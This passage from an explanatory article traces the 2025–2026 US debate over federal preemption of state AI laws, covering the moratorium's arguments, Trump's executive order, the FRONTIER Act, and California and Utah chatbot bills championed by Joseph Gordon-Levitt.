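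Frazier and Thierer answered that states could fill such gaps with laws that don't single out AI. They suggested that a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending. But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so a lender could have argued that the suggested law was unenforceable unless it put the same duties on human loan officers.

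In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against a ban on state AI laws, citing scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with chatbots, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). They enforce the general laws and did not think them sufficient. They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but they also know better than most what they can prove in court under existing law.

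### Replies from Meta and the Fortune audience

When Gordon-Levitt's New York Times video came out, Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded to its chatbot claims by pointing out on X that Gordon-Levitt's wife had been on the board of OpenAI, a rival of Meta. Viewers might reasonably have wanted to know this, but it has no bearing on the key claim, that Meta's documents listed those replies as acceptable.

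Stephen Messer, an AI entrepreneur in the conference audience, raised a more substantial objection. He said that privacy rules had ruined the American facial recognition industry and let China take a dominant lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt replied that opponents of regulation "often cherry-pick" bad laws to argue against all laws, and he called for "a good middle ground".

His reply was reasonable but didn't address the example. If Messer was right about facial recognition, one badly judged rule can make a country lose an industry, and a state could make the same mistake with AI. But China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, as Obsolete pointed out, and its developers have still narrowed the American lead from years to months. That is good evidence against the idea that any regulation would make the United States lose the AI race, but weaker evidence about a patchwork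 of state laws, because Chinese companies answer to one national government, not fifty state legislatures.

### The case for the moratorium

Thierer made the supporters' case to a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed the bill. He argued that American technology companies led the world because Congress had let the internet be "born free" in the 1990s. He said state legislators now threatened to harm AI in the way he believed European regulation had harmed Europe's digital industry.

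An AI developer usually sells to customers in every state, so a strict law in California can in practice set the rules for people in Texas who had no vote on it. Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states partly to deal with problems like this.

Thierer thought small companies would suffer most. Google can pay lawyers to help it follow fifty sets of rules. He asked the subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats before selling anything. If the cost keeps such people out of the market, laws meant to restrain the largest companies could protect them from competition.

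Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and legislators don't understand it. He wrote that some businesses exaggerate the dangers of AI to get laws that hurt open-source competitors, who publish their models for others to use. Gordon-Levitt's complaint, by contrast, was about lobbying against regulation.

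Ng supported laws against harmful uses such as non-consensual deepfake pornography. He objected to bills that make developers responsible for what others do with their models, such as California's SB 1047, whose veto Gordon-Levitt had criticised. He compared this to holding the maker of a hammer liable for how someone uses it. He argued that a pause would give regulators time to learn which risks were real, but conceded that ten years was perhaps too long and suggested a two-year pause on only the most problematic proposals.

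Supporters also said that Congress had limited state powers in similar ways before. In 1998 it stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, without creating a federal tax to replace them. Frazier and Thierer also cited the 1978 deregulation of airlines, when Congress barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. The moratorium would not have stopped Congress from passing its own AI rules.

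### The answers to it

The precedents are weaker than they look, because none of them stopped states from regulating the safety of a whole technology while leaving no federal safety rules in place. The 1998 law covered certain taxes, a much narrower subject than AI regulation. When Congress stopped states from controlling airline fares, the federal government continued to regulate airline safety. Thierer also cited a 2004 law on commercial space flight, but the pause in that law restricted federal safety regulators.

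The evidence for a harmful patchwork is also thin. Obsolete asked the moratorium's supporters for examples of state AI laws that conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a direct conflict. Companies can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere.

That still costs money, which small companies can least afford, but the amount depends on the law. Frazier and Thierer warned that the RAISE Act would burden startups with reports and audits, but the act was aimed at developers of the most powerful models, which few startups can afford to build. Their argument applies better to Colorado's act, which also covers businesses that merely use AI in important decisions. Thierer's figure of more than 1,000 bills is also a poor measure of the burden, because companies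 have to obey only the ones that pass.

Sanders and Schneier replied that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. The European comparison is a good answer to Google but not to the entrepreneur in the garage. The comparison with other industries is partly mistaken, since federal standards override many state rules for drugs and medical devices, as Frazier and Thierer noted. Those industries show that a national standard can work, but the moratorium did not provide one for AI.

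Sanders and Schneier were more convincing on the value of trying different laws. They argued that states can act quickly, suit laws to local needs and learn from one another, and that the results could inform better federal policy. Ng's own example supports them, because the Texas legislators he praised for greatly scaling back their AI bill did so after coming to understand the technology better, without a moratorium. A ban on enforcement would have made such learning harder, because nobody can find out how well a law works if no state may enforce it.

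The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports some state AI bills and opposes others, argued that Congress is far slower than the states to deal with new technology, so the moratorium could leave AI without new rules for a decade. State legislators called the choice between many state laws and one federal law a "false choice" because the federal law did not exist, according to ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"*.

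The history of privacy law gives this fear some support. California passed a broad data privacy law in 2018 amid industry warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, said the companies that tell states to wait for Congress also make it impossible for Congress to act. The moratorium would also have weakened Congress's bargaining position, because companies already free of state AI laws would have had little reason to accept federal rules.

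### Facts and values

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could measure what state AI laws cost small companies, and whether those companies stay out of states with strict rules. Court cases will show whether consumer protection law can deal with chatbots that harm children. Whether Congress would have used a ten-year pause to write national rules can only be judged from its past record.

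Better evidence would not settle who should bear the risk in the meantime. Ng feared bad laws more than gaps in the law, and would have accepted some preventable harm to keep AI development open. Gordon-Levitt would rather slow the companies down than leave children unprotected while Congress decides. People who agree about every drawback can also disagree about whether Utah should be free to protect its residents in ways other states would not choose.

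## The ban's return and his work for state laws

By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI laws. House Republicans had failed to get a ban into the defence bill, President Trump had tried to restrain the states by executive order, and a much narrower bill was pending in the House. Gordon-Levitt campaigned for AI bills in California and Utah, but neither became law.

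### The defence bill

The attempt that prompted Gordon-Levitt's November 2025 video lasted about three weeks. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again promoting language to stop states enforcing their AI laws. In a letter of 26 November from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, the signatories told the leaders of both parties that they strongly opposed putting a "sweeping moratorium" in the defence bill, the NDAA. On 2 December House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill was not the best place for the ban. The final text, published a few days later, left it out.

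The ban was harder to pass through the NDAA than through the budget bill. Senators could filibuster the NDAA, so Republicans could not pass it alone, and few of them wanted to endanger a defence bill over AI. Gordon-Levitt had asked people to call Congress, but nobody has shown how much the calls mattered.

### Trump's executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he called for Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws in the meantime.

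The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The task force has to persuade a judge to block a law, and if it loses, the state can go on enforcing the law.

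The order also used federal money to put pressure on states. It directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to deny states with listed laws their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its broadband connections. Other agencies were to consider offering grants only to states that had no conflicting AI laws or agreed not to enforce theirs while they received the money. This resembled Senator Cruz's plan, which the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove. But Congress can attach new conditions to federal grants, while an agency can impose only conditions that Congress has allowed. The order reflected this limit by withholding BEAD funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

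An executive order cannot preempt state law on its own, because it only directs how the executive branch uses powers it already has. Preemption requires a statute, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the signing that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a statute that would preempt state laws, which implied that the order could not do so itself.

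That draft was to exempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed statute, not to the task force. However, the White House said it would not target state laws protecting children and consumers, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. In July 2026 the commission sought comments on a draft statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's AI act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Implied preemption is an established doctrine, but courts decide whether two laws conflict, and a policy statement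 does not bind them.

Colorado weakened its act before any court had ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had criticised the original act since the day he signed it.

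The Associated Press reported a month later that the White House had given no sign that it had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. Broadband Breakfast later mentioned the Colorado litigation, so the AP was probably wrong about the court action, unless it was not counting cases that a company had started.

Other states kept working on AI laws. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told the Associated Press. The Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously to make developers of the most advanced models hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own safety policies. The bill's sponsor, asked about Trump's threat, said her state was "pretty independent".

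### From ten years to three

In March 2026 the White House published an outline of the law it wanted. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

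Besides differing in length from the ten-year moratorium, the draft differed by leaving alone state laws on the use and deployment of AI and by including federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would still preempt a law artists cared about, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Human Artistry Campaign had defended such disclosure, and Gordon-Levitt had promoted a similar bill.

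The effect the bill would have had on laws about chatbots and children is less clear. A rule against chatbots having romantic conversations with children is about use, but complying may require a company to change how it trains the model. Some safety groups thought the preemption would reach further in practice than the sponsors intended. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, as reported in Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

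The sponsors then narrowed it. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. One of them, the California Democrat Scott Peters, said that advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The new bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and their laws protecting minors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*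 (2026). The summary lists safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets of preemption and does not mention a three-year limit.

This is a much better offer to the states than the moratorium was, because the federal government would regulate the risks that states no longer could. It also answers part of Gordon-Levitt's argument, which relied on Congress doing nothing. The remaining objection is that a state could not go further if the federal rules proved too weak.

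### After the midterms

The House did not vote on the bill before the elections. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed H.R. 9925 as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Democrats then won both chambers in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counted 256 House seats for the Democrats to 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. Illinois, for example, could keep an auditing rule stricter than the federal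 one. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is hard when a law is stricter than the federal one in one respect and looser in another.

A floor would be harder to pass because companies would still face different rules in different states, which would remove most of what the industry hoped to gain from preemption. The Democrats have 55 senators, five short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump. They will need Republican votes, and some Republicans will probably want a ceiling in return. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that her party should not wait until the 2028 election to act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, wrote that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a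 federal standard.

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, and its supporters will almost certainly have to start again. In the meantime, state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the states change them.

### Two chatbot bills in California

Gordon-Levitt had defended the states' power to regulate AI, but he was often unhappy with how they used it. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064, the stricter of two bills about companion chatbots and children, and signed the other, SB 243.

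AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. SB 243 lets companies offer companion chatbots but requires them to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If companies know a user is a minor, they must also try to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

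Newsom wrote in his veto message that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. He thought young people needed to learn to use AI safely. Gordon-Levitt accused him of being too scared to sign the bill and pointed to the money that technology companies had put into super PACs.

Newsom's objection had some merit. Chatbots' replies are unpredictable, so few companies could be confident that their chatbot was incapable of a harmful one, and the safest way to comply would have been to exclude minors. Supporters of AB 1064 could reply that a company that can't make a companion chatbot safe for children shouldn't offer it to them.

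The accusation about money is harder to support. Technology trade groups lobbied against AB 1064, but two weeks before vetoing it, Newsom had signed SB 53, a safety law for advanced models that parts of the industry had opposed. His record fits a preference for moderate regulation better than a fear of signing any.

### Utah's HB 286

On 27 January 2026 Gordon-Levitt went to the Utah Capitol to support HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google. National groups working on the bill had put the two men in touch, Deseret News (2026) reported. The bill had four main duties for AI companies:

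- publish plans for public safety and for protecting children
- be honest about the risks of their models
- report safety incidents
- not retaliate against employees who raise concerns

The penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Gordon-Levitt spoke to a House committee for about four minutes. He said AI could do a great deal of good in science and medicine, but that profit was the only principle guiding its development. He again exaggerated about the law, saying there were more rules for making and selling a sandwich than for AI. He said Utah had led the way in protecting children from "predatory tech companies" and asked the committee to "please do the right thing and pass this bill", as quoted in KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*.

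Two opponents at the hearing came from organisations that backed the moratorium. The trade group TechNet called the bill "overly prescriptive and untested" and said it would make Utah "an outlier nationally". May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute said the bill did not clearly define "severe emotional distress" to minors, which would leave AI companies to interpret it. Her objection was better, because a company facing a $1 million penalty needs to know what it must prevent. Paul Cutler, a Republican on the committee, also wanted clearer definitions, but he and all his colleagues voted to send the bill to the full House.

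In February the White House told the leaders of Utah's Senate that it was categorically opposed to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. The legislature ended its session in March without passing it. The White House had said it would leave child-safety laws alone, but HB 286 combined child protection with rules on the risks of advanced AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could probably require the child protection plans but not the reports on catastrophic risk.

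The moratorium's defeat left California and Utah free to pass these bills, but opponents stopped both by ordinary political means. In Utah, which Republicans control, a Republican president's staff helped defeat a Republican's bill without a lawsuit or a federal statute. Gordon-Levitt's claim that a ban would leave Utah unable to protect its own children was about the state's legal power. Utah still had that power in 2026, but its legislators chose not to use it for HB 286.

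### "Shutting them down"

On 17 March the UN's Internet Governance Forum made Gordon-Levitt its "global advocate for human-centric digital governance", a voluntary role. He had criticised the moratorium at the forum the year before.

His language also became harsher. At a TIME dinner in September 2026, he said that AI companies were "operating in such a way that the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls on Government to Shut Down and Regulate AI Companies*). Eight months earlier he had supported HB 286, which would have let the companies keep operating if they published their plans and told the truth about risks. But he was criticizing how today's companies behave, which need not mean that he wanted to end AI. He had already called in 2025 for a stop to the development of superintelligence.

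Of the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a shutdown power. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it sets the threshold for catastrophe at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This power would not cover the conduct Gordon-Levitt has complained about most, such as romantic chatbots for children and the unpaid use of artists' work.

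In October he told The New York Times in a video interview that AI models were being "trained to hijack your intimacy" and that people should worry about those building them (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). His fears included the decline of democracy and human empathy, and he said it would be "totalitarianism" if AI companies took over the whole economy, as they were betting they would. Asked why anyone should listen to an actor, he recommended reading the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio instead, and offered himself as "a shortcut" for people who didn't want to.

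He was hopeful that the UN could help regulate AI worldwide. The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* reports no interview comments from him about preemption or the FRONTIER Act, although Congress was closer to a bipartisan deal on state AI laws than when he made his November video.
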